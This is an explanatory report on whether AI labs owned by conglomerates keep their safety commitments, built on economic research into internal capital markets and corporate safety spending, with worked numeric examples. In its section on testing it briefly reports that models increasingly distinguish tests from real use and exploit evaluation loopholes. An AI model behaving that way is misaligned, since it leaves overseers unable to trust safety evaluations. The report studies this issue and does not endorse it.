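# Do AI safety commitments survive inside conglomerates that subsidize their AI labs?

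## What is a cross-subsidized AI lab, and what would count as its safety commitments surviving?

A cross-subsidized AI lab is an AI developer whose owner funds it partly with money from another business. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. The Grok models come from a unit of SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells satellite internet. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, have no such owner and must rely on money from customers and investors.

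Many AI companies have published promises to test their models for dangerous abilities before release and, if the tests find any, to add safeguards or in some cases stop. Keeping these promises takes money and time, so it matters who funds the lab. A lab with a rich parent company doesn't have to win over investors every few months, so it may be able to be more careful. But the parent also has authority over the lab and may want the new model in a product soon. No study has measured which of these effects is larger in AI labs.

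### The terms, and a small example

A conglomerate is a company that runs several distinct businesses under one headquarters. Some definitions include only companies whose businesses are unrelated, but this report also uses the word for technology groups such as Alphabet and Amazon, whose businesses overlap. The parent is the company that owns and controls an AI lab along with other businesses. Each business is a division, even if it is a separate legal company.

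Divisions usually get their money from headquarters, not from a bank or the stock market. Economists call this an internal capital market. *Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2013) defines a firm with such a market as one that finances its projects centrally, from its own resources or from a pool of capital it has raised outside. The arrangement is very common. *Internal versus External Capital Markets* (Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994) found 31,419 business units under 3,799 parent companies in a corporate directory, about eight per parent. Its example is General Electric, which funded its own appliance and plastics units, while two comparable stand-alone companies, Maytag and A. Schulman, had to raise money directly.

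Cross-subsidy means covering one division's costs with cash earned by another. Suppose a company's search business produces $100 billion of spare cash a year. The company's AI lab earns $10 billion and spends $30 billion, including $1.5 billion on safety. The $20 billion of search cash that covers the lab's shortfall is the cross-subsidy.

An independent version of the same lab would have to raise the $20 billion from outside investors. If they valued it at $200 billion, including the new money, it would have to sell them a tenth of the company. If they would invest only $15 billion, the lab would face a financing constraint, meaning that it couldn't fund all its worthwhile spending because outside money was costly or unavailable. It would then have to cut $5 billion from its plans. Eliminating the entire $1.5 billion safety budget would cover less than a third of that, so safety is not the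 obvious place to cut. But safety tests also take weeks before a launch, and a lab short of cash may care more about saving that time than about saving the $1.5 billion.

Having a parent company doesn't remove the risk of a funding shortfall. If search has a bad year and headquarters sends only $15 billion, the owned lab has the same gap in its budget as an independent lab would, but different people decide how to fill it.

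That difference in control is the main point of Gertner and colleagues' paper. They define an owner as whoever has the right to decide anything a contract leaves open. In their example, an investor sees that a plant's equipment needs maintenance. An investor who owns the plant gets the work done, while one who has only lent money can only suggest it to the manager, who decides. Stein (1995), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, similarly notes that a headquarters has the authority to move funds between projects and a bank does not. These economists were not writing about AI, but the analogy is close. A parent company has the authority to order its lab to do more safety testing or to finish testing by a deadline, while an outside investor can only press for either.

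### Who owns which lab

Control distinguishes an owned lab from an independent one. An independent lab must fund itself from its own revenue and outside investors. The table sorts the leading labs by whether they are owned or independent as of December 2026.

| Parent or controlling body | Lab or models | Main sources of money besides AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Advertising, cloud computing |
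| SpaceX | xAI (Grok) | Satellite internet, rocket launches |
| Meta | In-house lab | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| Microsoft | In-house lab | Business software, cloud computing |
| Amazon | In-house lab (Nova) | Cloud computing, online retail |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Online retail, cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Advertising on video apps |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Games, messaging, payments |
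| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | OpenAI (GPT) | None; own revenue and outside investors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders | Anthropic (Claude) | None; own revenue and outside investors |

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese lab, fits the scheme badly. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work.

The last two rows need explaining. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of its directors. A company set up by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

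Large companies nevertheless own sizable stakes in both labs. Microsoft received 27% of OpenAI in the restructuring of October 2025 (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). That share has probably shrunk, because OpenAI has kept raising money, including a reported $11 billion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if converted in full. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, reads such stakes as hedges, since a company whose own models fall behind would still own part of a lab that has kept up.

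A shareholder without votes may have other ways to influence a lab. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and that about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of its large partners. Money also flows from labs to their investors, the reverse of a subsidy. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. These ties make OpenAI and Anthropic less than fully independent, but they still belong among the independent labs because none of these investors can move money in and out of them at will or give their managers orders.

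A lab owned by a larger company may also have substantial revenue of its own. SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and capital spending of more than twice that. According to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), the revenue figure includes the social network X and computing power leased to Anthropic and Google.

### What safety spending buys, and why nobody notices when it goes

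Safety spending is the money, staff, computing power and time that a lab uses to find or reduce the harm its models could do. It covers attacking a model before release to see whether it will help with a weapon or a computer intrusion. It also covers research into why models misbehave, filters that catch dangerous requests, monitoring after release, and protecting the model from theft. Computing power and time count because chips that run safety experiments are not training the next model, and safety work can delay a release.

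A safety commitment is a published promise about testing, safeguards, disclosure or halting development. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such commitments in 2025, and most measures of this kind remain voluntary.

A lab can cut safety spending without anyone outside noticing. Company accounts rarely list it separately, and safety work overlaps with product work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse certain requests is doing both, so a company can reclassify people by renaming their team. Outsiders also don't see how a lab divides its chips, and a cut in testing from six weeks to two wouldn't appear in the accounts.

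The benefits also come late. Research into controlling models more capable than today's will help when those models exist, possibly under a different chief executive, but dropping it saves money this year.

Safety cuts are also hard to detect, even for someone who is watching, because serious accidents are rare. In an invented example, a lab has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year with a full safety program and a 4% chance with half the program. The chance of three years without a serious accident is about 94% with the full program (0.98³) and 88% with half of it (0.96³), so an observer who sees three such years learns almost nothing about which program the lab was running. A manager who halves the program and leaves after three years will usually appear to have removed waste.

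Testing ought to fill this gap because it can reveal a danger before an accident does, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Because a lab needs more effort to get the same assurance, a flat safety budget may provide less assurance over time.

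### Three tests of survival

Accident records provide too little information to judge whether a safety commitment has survived. Three other tests are useful: whether the resources for it are still there, whether the lab keeps its promises when doing so harms its interests, and whether someone still has the power to halt work. A lab can pass some of these tests without passing all of them.

Resource commitments are the simplest to state but the hardest to measure. If the lab described earlier, which spends $30 billion in total and $1.5 billion on safety, doubles its total spending and raises its safety budget to $2 billion, safety spending grows by a third but falls from 5% of the total to 3.3%. Whether that is a cut depends on the work, because some tests cost about the same for a large model as for a small one, while others grow with the range of things a model can do. The sensible standard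 is whether safety work keeps pace with the models' abilities. The shares of staff and computing power devoted to safety are rough measures of this, but they are better than dollars alone.

Keeping a promise when it is easy is weak evidence that a lab would keep it under pressure. Better evidence comes when the promised tests are unfinished and a rival has just released a better model, or the parent has announced a launch date. A lab can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Revision is sometimes honest, because people learn that a test was useless or a threshold was in the wrong place. Timing helps distinguish honest revision from evasion. If a lab weakens a rule shortly before the rule would have constrained it, and puts nothing of similar strength in its place, the commitment has not survived, even though the lab never violated the text.

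A lab passes the test of authority if a particular person or body can stop a training run or a release, gets the information needed to do so, and doesn't need the consent of those who would lose money. The economists' idea of ownership matters here because no safety document foresees every case, and whoever holds the owner's rights decides the cases it doesn't cover. For Google DeepMind that is ultimately Alphabet, and for Anthropic it is a board whose majority the trust elects. Neither arrangement guarantees a halt. A parent's chief executive can quickly stop a project, but can just as quickly overrule someone else who stopped it. A trust may have excellent powers and never use them. Actual use is the best evidence of authority, though a power to halt may go unused for years because nothing called for it.

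### The comparison, and why nobody can observe it

The question is whether the same lab, with the same people, models, rivals, laws and date, would do better on these tests inside a parent company or raising its own money. For any one test, the effect of ownership is the lab's result with a parent minus its result without one. A parent can affect the result by changing how much money the lab has and who gives the orders, and one change may improve the result while the other worsens it. For example, a parent could double the safety team but take away its power to delay a launch.

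Google DeepMind has a parent, so nobody can see what it would have done in 2026 without one. Comparing it with Anthropic doesn't solve this, because the two also differ in founders, products, age and much else, and there are only about a dozen leading labs in the world to compare.

Research on conglomerates shows how easy it is to blame a parent company for weaknesses its subsidiaries already had. Early studies found that the stock market valued conglomerates below comparable collections of stand-alone firms, and many economists concluded that headquarters wasted money. Maksimovic and Phillips review later work that overturned much of that conclusion. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf found that most of the drop in value after a diversifying acquisition arose because the acquired firms were already valued at a discount. Other researchers found that the early studies had matched large, old conglomerates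 with small, young firms. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI labs. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes the February 2026 merger as a lifeline for a company with billions in debt and little revenue. SpaceX's ownership did not cause any weaknesses that xAI's safety work already had by then.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Economists have compared divisions with stand-alone firms in the same industry, as Scharfstein did for 165 conglomerates in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*. These studies have decent samples, but they measure investment in general and seldom safety. Studies of safety in other industries, where accidents and inspections leave records, are more relevant to safety commitments but involve technology less like AI. Rules that protect one division from its parent, as in banking or utilities, offer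 another analogy.

Evidence from the AI labs themselves is more relevant but much scarcer. One source is a change of ownership, which lets us compare the same lab before and after, with roughly the same founders and models. The xAI merger is such a case, but regulators were already pressing the company because its chatbot had spread sexualized images, so a later improvement might be due to that pressure rather than to SpaceX. The other source is the record of what labs did when keeping a promise would have hurt their business. Researchers can study this record without access to budgets, but it probably overrepresents failures, because a broken promise is more likely to make the news than a launch quietly postponed for a month to keep one.

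## How does a headquarters share money among its divisions?

When a conglomerate owns an AI lab, its headquarters sets the lab's budget along with those of its other businesses, such as advertising, cloud computing or rockets. Economists disagree about how well headquarters divides the money. Some expect it to fund whatever will earn the most, while others expect division managers to lobby and threaten until the weakest divisions get too much. There is evidence for both views, but almost all of it comes from American companies between the late 1970s and the 2008 financial crisis, and none comes from AI labs.

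### Picking winners

Winner-picking means moving money to the divisions that headquarters expects to earn the most. In Stein's standard model of it, outside investors limit how much they provide because they know that managers like running big businesses whether or not they are profitable. The company therefore has less money than it could profitably use, and headquarters has to decide which division gets less than it could use.

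Suppose a company has a weak division and a strong one. If the weak division invests *I* billion dollars, it later brings in 4√*I* billion, while the strong division brings in 8√*I* billion. Because of the square roots, each extra billion earns less than the one before. With unlimited money, the company would put $4 billion into the weak division and $16 billion into the strong one, since any dollar beyond that would bring back less than a dollar, but it has only $10 billion to invest.

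| Invested in weak division | Invested in strong division | Weak division brings in | Strong division brings in | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.94 billion | $17.89 billion | $26.83 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.32 billion | $21.91 billion | $28.23 billion |
| $2.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $5.66 billion | $22.63 billion | $28.28 billion |
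| $1.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $4.00 billion | $24.00 billion | $28.00 billion |

The best split is $2 billion for the weak division and $8 billion for the strong one, where one more dollar would bring back about $1.41 in either division. With an equal split, the last dollar brings back 89 cents in the weak division and $1.79 in the strong one, so the company gains by moving money from the weak division to the strong one.

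Suppose the two divisions are separate companies and each can borrow $5 billion against its own assets. They end up with the equal split. A headquarters that owns both can borrow the same $10 billion against the same assets and put $8 billion of it into the strong division. This brings in $1.45 billion more than the equal split. Stein's central result is that headquarters can create value even when it doesn't increase the total amount the company can borrow.

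A bank that lent to both companies couldn't do the same. If it offered the weak company only $2 billion, that company's manager would use the remaining collateral to borrow the other $3 billion from another bank. Headquarters can prevent this because it owns the weak division's assets, and the manager can't pledge them without its consent. Ownership also gives headquarters more reason than a bank has to study the businesses closely, because it can act on what it learns.

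This works even if the chief executive enjoys running a large company and wants to spend more in total than investors would like. Once the total is fixed, the $2 billion and $8 billion split also gives her the largest company to run.

She doesn't need to be very well informed either. If she overestimates both divisions by half, she still chooses the same split, because only their relative merits matter. Mistakes that affect only one division do the harm, and they are more likely when the businesses have little in common. Stein suggests that internal capital markets may therefore work better in companies with a relatively narrow focus. By that reasoning, a search company can probably judge an AI lab's budget better than a rocket company can.

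Winner-picking, in which headquarters ranks uses of money by what it expects them to earn, may help an AI lab without helping its safety work. A lab with excellent prospects ranks high, but a month of extra testing does so only if executives take into account the accident it might prevent.

### Paying a manager with someone else's budget

Stein also studied how this process can fail. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein (2000) ask why conglomerates would prop up their weakest divisions, as many observers think they do, if even a selfish chief executive prefers the best split. A chief executive might have a pet project, but that wouldn't explain why money would keep going to weak divisions in particular. Scharfstein and Stein look for the answer in the behavior of the division managers.

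Their model has two periods. In the first, each manager divides his time between running his division and making himself attractive to other employers, for instance by attending conferences and accepting pointless speaking engagements. In the second, the chief executive shares out new investment and has to persuade the managers to stay, because a replacement would produce less. A manager stays if

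*w* + γθ*k*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*).

On the left, *w* is any extra pay. The division's productivity is θ, and it produces θ*k*(*I*) with new investment *I*. The manager gets a small share γ of this output as perks and status. On the right, *g*(*r*) is the value of the best job he could get elsewhere after spending *r* of his time on his résumé.

The manager of a weak division is more likely to cause trouble. He gives up little by spending time away from work, because his division wasn't producing much anyway. He also has less to look forward to if he stays, because an efficient budget gives his division little new investment. The manager of a strong division may get so much satisfaction from running a growing business that he needs no extra pay.

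This explains why the weak division's manager might get a raise, but not why his division would get extra investment. Shareholders would prefer to pay him in cash and leave the investment budget alone. But the chief executive is an employee too, and Scharfstein and Stein assume that she can spend any unused part of the operating budget on herself, for example on unnecessary travel. Each dollar she adds to the manager's salary then costs her a dollar, while a dollar lost through bad investment costs her only a small fraction of that. They admit that this assumption is extreme, but she also gains by keeping salaries down if we assume only that her own pay depends on reported profits.

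The two divisions in the table show how lopsided the chief executive's choice can be. Suppose each dollar the weak division brings in is worth one cent to its manager, and each dollar the whole company brings in is worth one cent to her. She moves $500 million from the strong division to the weak one, which raises the weak division's budget from $2 billion to $2.5 billion and cuts the strong division's from $8 billion to $7.5 billion. The weak division then brings in about $670 million more, which is worth $6.7 million to its manager. The whole company brings in about $50 million less, which costs her $0.5 million. Giving the manager the same $6.7 million as salary would have cost her the full amount. She therefore moves the investment money, and shareholders lose about $50 million because she wanted to avoid a $6.7 million raise.

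Corporate socialism means that a headquarters evens out investment across its divisions, so weak ones get too much and strong ones too little. In the model, this happens only when one division is strong and the other is weak. The weak division's manager threatens to leave, and the chief executive can take money from the strong division without having to compensate its manager, who is content to stay. If both divisions are strong, neither manager threatens to leave. If both are weak, both managers do, and taking money from one only makes him more expensive to keep, so the chief executive pays both in cash and splits the investment efficiently. Lobbying can also spread, because a manager who would otherwise have worked hard may start working on his résumé if he expects a colleague's lobbying to cut his budget.

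An AI lab could be on either side of this transaction. If it loses money and looks weak, its managers may lobby successfully for more money than it deserves. But Scharfstein and Stein also consider that managers in a good industry may get outside offers more easily. They expect their result to hold if this effect is moderate but acknowledge that a large enough effect would reverse it. AI may well be such a case, since labs compete hard for one another's leading researchers. The head of a promising lab might then get extra investment from headquarters at the expense of less promising businesses.

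### Buying cooperation

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) reaches a similar result with a less self-interested headquarters. In its model, headquarters can decide where investment goes but can't promise how the divisions will share the profits, which they will bargain over later. *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2006) explains that each division manager then chooses between an efficient project, which creates the most value for the company, and a defensive one, which creates less but leaves him with gains that other divisions can't easily take.

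*The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses Gucci as an example. Gucci's handbag and perfume lines both benefit when each protects the brand's reputation for quality, but either could increase its own profits for a while, at the other's expense, by letting quality slip.

The manager with the best opportunities has the strongest reason to be defensive, because he expects to give up more in bargaining than he gets back. Headquarters can make him less defensive by moving capital to the weaker division, which then has more to share. Some of that capital earns less than it could have, but the company may still come out ahead if both divisions cooperate. When it does, a chief executive who cares only about shareholders would subsidize the weaker division.

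Rajan and colleagues expect money to flow to the better divisions when divisions have similar resources and opportunities, as in Stein's model. As the divisions become more different, money can start to flow to the least efficient ones. The researchers tested this on American companies from 1980 to 1993. According to NBER, an earlier version of the study used 108,050 yearly observations of company segments and found that diversified firms were worth 9.6% less on average than comparable single-business firms. Some were worth more, but the firms whose divisions had very different prospects did worst.

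The Gucci example also applies to AI safety, although it wasn't devised with AI in mind. A serious accident at a lab would hurt the reputation of the parent's other products. The lab bears the cost of preventing it but the whole company benefits, so a lab manager who cares mostly about his own results will spend too little on prevention. A headquarters that recognized this could pay for the safety work itself. Finding out whether parents actually do so requires evidence about particular companies, which the model doesn't provide.

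### The oil companies in 1986

These theories all assume that one division's money affects another's investment. That is hard to establish, because a company's businesses often do well or badly together. A recession in Texas hurts both a restaurant chain and an oil field there, so the restaurants might stop expanding even if they never received any money from the oil field.

The collapse of oil prices in 1986 offered a better test. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, studied how oil companies treated their subsidiaries outside the oil business, such as Mobil's Montgomery Ward department stores and chemical makers that benefited from cheaper oil as a raw material. The prospects of these subsidiaries gave no reason to cut investment in them. Yet the oil companies significantly reduced their non-oil investment compared with the median in each industry. The cuts were concentrated in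 units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, went back to the accounts of the 26 companies in this sample and disputed the explanation. If a new shortage of cash forced the cuts, he reasoned, then cash flow should have fallen by more than investment did. Only 12 companies passed this test:

- Six had more cash flow in 1986 than in 1985. DuPont's rose by over $750 million, but it cut its capital spending by $309 million.
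- Seven cut investment by far more than their cash flow had fallen. At Unocal, the cut was over five times as large as the fall.
- One company, Litton, had less cash flow and spent more.

The companies were also not short of money. They held $31.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of 1986, or 124% of their capital spending that year. More than half bought back their own shares, and 12 issued public bonds. After Schnure applied all his tests, only two companies looked financially constrained. Both were probably already constrained in 1985, and one of them, Zapata, had defaulted on some of its debt.

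Schnure concludes that oil cash flow had no significant effect on investment in the non-oil units, and that the companies invested less because they saw fewer good projects. His evidence doesn't fully support this. He shows convincingly that most of the companies could have afforded to keep investing, but headquarters can cut a subsidy without being short of money. Executives whose main business has just shrunk may become cautious about every division or decide to return the cash to shareholders. This possibility is more worrying for a subsidized division than the one Lamont had in mind, because a large cash reserve at the parent wouldn't protect it.

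Lamont's finding about subsidized units has its own weaknesses. A unit that invested unusually heavily in 1985 would probably have invested less in 1986 whatever happened to oil, because unusual years tend not to repeat. There may also have been very few subsidized units, since by Schnure's count only 5 of the 39 non-oil units had invested more than their pretax income in 1985. So the study is good evidence that trouble in the main business spreads to other divisions, but weaker evidence that subsidized divisions suffer most.

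### Which divisions get the money

Larger samples confirm that money moves between divisions but don't show much winner-picking. Shin and Stulz (1998), in *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?*, used segment accounts to show that a division's investment depended on the cash flow of the company's other divisions, but significantly more on its own. Divisions of highly diversified companies depended less on their own cash flow than comparable single-business firms did, so belonging to a conglomerate gave their investment some protection when that cash flow fell.

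Shin and Stulz found that a division's investment was no more sensitive to the other divisions' cash flow when it had good opportunities than when it had poor ones. This is surprising because, if headquarters were favoring the most promising divisions, extra cash from one division should have gone mainly to those with better opportunities.

One possible reason is inertia. In an earlier working paper, *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*, Shin and Stulz (1996) proposed the bureaucratic rigidity hypothesis, in which each division's share of the budget stays about the same whatever its opportunities. This can happen without anyone lobbying for it or even wanting it. An AI lab funded this way would get more money in the company's good years and less in its bad ones, and a new danger in the lab's models would not by itself bring it more.

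*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, Scharfstein's study of 165 conglomerates that existed in 1979, found a pattern closer to corporate socialism. In manufacturing, divisions in industries with good investment opportunities tended to invest less than stand-alone firms in the same industry, and divisions in industries with poor opportunities tended to invest more. The study measures these opportunities by Q, the ratio of the market value of an industry's firms to the cost of replacing their assets, which is high when investors expect new investment in the industry to pay well.

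The pattern was stronger in the conglomerates' smaller divisions. It was also stronger in companies whose top managers owned few shares, which supports Scharfstein and Stein's explanation more than Rajan and colleagues'. If the subsidies were a sensible way to secure cooperation, executives with more of their own money at stake should have been just as willing to pay them.

By 1994, only 53 of these 165 conglomerates were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one core business, and the remaining 57 had disappeared, nearly all through acquisition. The companies that narrowed their focus tended to sell their smaller divisions, and they then invested more like stand-alone firms. A small subsidized division therefore risked being sold as well as having its budget cut. These changes took place over fifteen years, though, a long period that included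 the 1980s, when conglomerates were broken up unusually often.

### When outside money dries up

The case for having a parent company is strongest in a financial crisis. Matvos and Seru (2011), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, tried to measure the costs and benefits of conglomerates together. They modeled a headquarters that dislikes large differences in profit among its divisions but can move money between them without going to outside investors. Using 203,708 yearly observations of divisions, starting in 1980, they estimated how strong that dislike must be to explain the investment they observed.

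A typical headquarters with two divisions behaved as if the weaker one were 12% more productive than it was and the stronger one 9% less productive. For the two divisions in the table, these errors change the best split of $2 billion and $8 billion to about $2.75 billion and $7.25 billion. The weak division gets 37% more than it should, but the company brings in only 0.4% less. That may be why such distortions can last for years, since a large change in a small division's budget barely affects the parent's results. An unjustified cut to a small division would also barely affect them.

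The benefit appears when outside finance becomes expensive. Matvos and Seru track this with the TED spread, the difference between the interest rate banks charge each other and the rate on short-term US government debt. When the spread is below 1 percentage point, the cost of outside money hardly changes. At 1.5 points it is almost 50% higher, and at 2 points over 250% higher.

They then ran their model again, changing only the financial conditions to match those of 2007 to 2010. Stand-alone firms could no longer raise money for good projects, while conglomerates moved more of their own money toward their productive divisions. This offset 16% to 30% of the financial stress, compared with firms that had no internal capital market. The results depend on the model being roughly right about how headquarters behaves. But the model passed a fairly demanding test, because it used only data from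 before the crisis and its predictions still resembled what companies did between 2007 and 2009.

Conglomerates gave some protection, but most of the stress still reached their divisions. They mainly protected the productive ones. A headquarters that becomes better at allocating money in a crisis has less to spare for a division it had been supporting out of habit.

### Later doubts about corporate socialism

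Much of the evidence for corporate socialism compares divisions with stand-alone firms, and researchers have since found serious problems with this comparison. A division's shares don't trade, so researchers can't observe its Q and instead use the typical Q of stand-alone firms in its industry. If this figure describes the opportunities of stand-alone firms better than those of divisions, divisions will seem to ignore opportunities they never had.

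The segment accounts are unreliable too. Companies decide what to report as a segment. Maksimovic and Phillips cite Hyland's finding that up to a quarter of reported changes in the number of segments came from new reporting practices rather than changes in the business. Using census records, Villalonga found that in over 80% of cases, the industry code the standard database assigned to a segment did not match the segment's largest industry.

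Maksimovic and Phillips also offer an explanation that doesn't involve lobbying. In their model, companies differ in how good they are at each industry, and management gets harder as a company grows. A company that excels in one industry therefore specializes in it, while one that is about equally good at two operates in both. As a result, a conglomerate has a lower market value relative to its assets than equally productive specialists, even if its headquarters wastes no money. Its smaller divisions also tend to be less productive than its larger ones. Some of what earlier researchers took for favoritism may therefore reflect which companies choose to diversify.

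One way around the problem is to follow the same business as its ownership changes. Chevalier examined firms in the years before they merged, when no common headquarters could have moved money between them. She found weaker versions of some patterns that others had blamed on headquarters. By contrast, Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein found that after parents spun off divisions as separate companies, the divisions' investment followed their opportunities much more closely, mostly because those in poor industries cut investment sharply. This is good evidence that their parents had been overfunding them. But parents tend to spin off divisions where the arrangement is working badly, so the result may not apply to divisions that stay.

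Khanna and Tice's study of retailers may be more relevant to technology groups, whose businesses are usually related. When Wal-Mart entered their markets, retailers that owned both discount stores and more expensive department stores adjusted investment to the profitability of each business more closely than companies that ran only discount stores did. This fits Stein's suggestion that headquarters does better when it oversees similar businesses, and gives a reason not to assume that Alphabet or Microsoft behaves like the sprawling conglomerates of 1979.

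*A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for risk, in a model of a company with two divisions and limited cash. When cash is plentiful, headquarters favors the more productive division, much as Stein would expect. When cash runs low, it favors the less risky division, even if that one is less productive. It may also sell a division, including a productive one, to raise money. All of this can happen in a company that has no internal politics and serves its shareholders perfectly.

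Dai and colleagues find support in the empirical literature for two claims, that headquarters generally tries to put money where it will do the most good and that lobbying gets in the way. Their reading seems fair. There is strong evidence that money moves between divisions and moderate evidence that weak divisions get too much on average, though the latter is weaker for companies whose businesses are related.

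### What a subsidized division can expect

A subsidized division should be financially safer than an independent company when outside investors stop investing. If the market for AI shares collapsed while advertising held up, a lab that needed $20 billion could still get it from its parent, while an independent lab might not be able to raise it. But the studies of past crises involved much smaller businesses. The average conglomerate division in Matvos and Seru's data had assets of about $1.3 billion. A lab that needs tens of billions a year could exhaust even a rich parent's spare cash, and the parent would then have to go to the same frightened investors. A division that is confident its parent will rescue it may also be less careful.

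The same division can also be hurt by trouble in an unrelated business. A fall in advertising revenue would not directly reduce an independent lab's income from selling AI models, but it could shrink the budget of a lab whose parent sells advertising. The oil companies' behavior suggests that this could happen even while the parent had plenty of cash. Dai and colleagues' model suggests that an AI lab would be especially vulnerable if cash did run short, because its returns are large but uncertain, and a cautious headquarters would protect its steadier businesses.

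Between crises, the division depends on headquarters' continued approval. An independent lab can approach another investor if one turns it down, but an owned lab has only one source of subsidy, so its managers have good reason to work on whatever headquarters wants. If headquarters wants a successful product launch, safety work may suffer even when the lab has all the money it asked for, but safety work benefits if headquarters is more afraid of a scandal.

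A safety team doesn't necessarily benefit when headquarters favors its lab. The lab's managers usually decide how to divide its budget, and teams within the lab can compete for money much as divisions do. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager gets concessions because the chief executive would lose output if the manager left. Safety researchers often have excellent offers from other labs, so they can also threaten to leave. But if the lab would launch its next model sooner without them, their managers may not mind losing them.

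## Does a company with more money spend more on safety?

A subsidy makes an AI lab safer only if the lab spends some of the money on safety work and not just on larger models. Nobody has measured this in AI labs, but economists have compared other companies' finances with government records of workplace injuries, chemical spills and emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants. Companies tend to have somewhat fewer accidents when they have more money, but rich companies can still neglect safety when managers are under pressure to meet a financial target.

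### Two uses for the same money

Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, model a firm that divides its money between production and preventing accidents. They had oil and chemical spills in mind, but the reasoning applies to any costly accident. The firm spends *K* on production and *M* on prevention, for a total of *I*. It has *W* of its own and raises *E* from outside, so *I* = *W* + *E*. It chooses *K* and *M* to maximize

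*F*(*K*, *z*) − *P*(*M*)*S* − *C*(*E*) − *I*.

*F* is the cash that production brings in, and each dollar spent on production brings in more when *z* is higher. *P* is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more on prevention. *S* is what an accident would cost the firm itself, including cleanup, lawsuits and lost output. *C* is the cost of raising outside money, beyond paying it back. Each additional dollar spent on production or prevention has less effect than the one before, and each additional outside dollar costs more to raise.

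The firm does best when its last dollar earns the same in both uses and just covers the cost of raising it:

∂*F*/∂*K* = −*P*′(*M*)*S* = 1 + *C*′(*E*).

λ denotes this common value. If λ is 2, the firm turns down any spending on production or prevention that would return less than two dollars per dollar spent.

Now give the firm one more dollar of its own. It needs less outside money, so λ falls by a small amount *x*, and the firm can accept slightly lower returns in both uses. Let *a* be the rate at which the return on production falls as *K* grows, *b* the same rate for prevention, and *c* the rate at which outside money gets more expensive as *E* grows. Production spending then rises by *x*/*a* and prevention by *x*/*b*. Whatever remains of the dollar replaces outside money, so *x* = *c*(1 − *x*/*a* − *x*/*b*). Solving for *x* and dividing by *b* gives the increase in prevention:

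d*M*/d*W* = *ac* / (*ab* + *ac* + *bc*).

Every term is positive, so a firm that relies on outside money spends more on prevention when it has more of its own.

Suppose instead that the market improves, and a small rise in *z* adds to the return on production at a rate *d*. The firm wants to produce more, raises more outside money and pushes λ up. Prevention is no more useful than before but now has to meet a higher standard. The same steps give

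d*M*/d*z* = −*cd* / (*ab* + *ac* + *bc*),

which is negative. Better business opportunities therefore make a firm that is short of money less safe.

Neither result applies to a firm that can pay for everything worthwhile itself. It raises no outside money, so λ stays at 1, and it can expand production without spending less on prevention.

### A worked example

Let all amounts be in billions of dollars, with *F* = 2*z*√*K*, *P* = *e*^(−*M*), *S* = 20 and *C* = *E*²/4. The condition for the best plan becomes

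*z*/√*K* = 20*e*^(−*M*) = 1 + *E*/2.

The accident probability is therefore λ/20. The table gives the solutions for two levels of the firm's own funds and two states of the market, with the unconstrained firm for comparison.

| Own funds (*W*) | Return to production (*z*) | Spent on production (*K*) | Spent on prevention (*M*) | Raised outside (*E*) | Accident probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
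| 2 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.01 | 2.45 | 1.46 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.41 | 2.00 | 3.41 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 4.55 | 2.14 | 2.69 | 11.7% |
| Unconstrained | 3 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Unconstrained | 5 | 25.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 5.0% |

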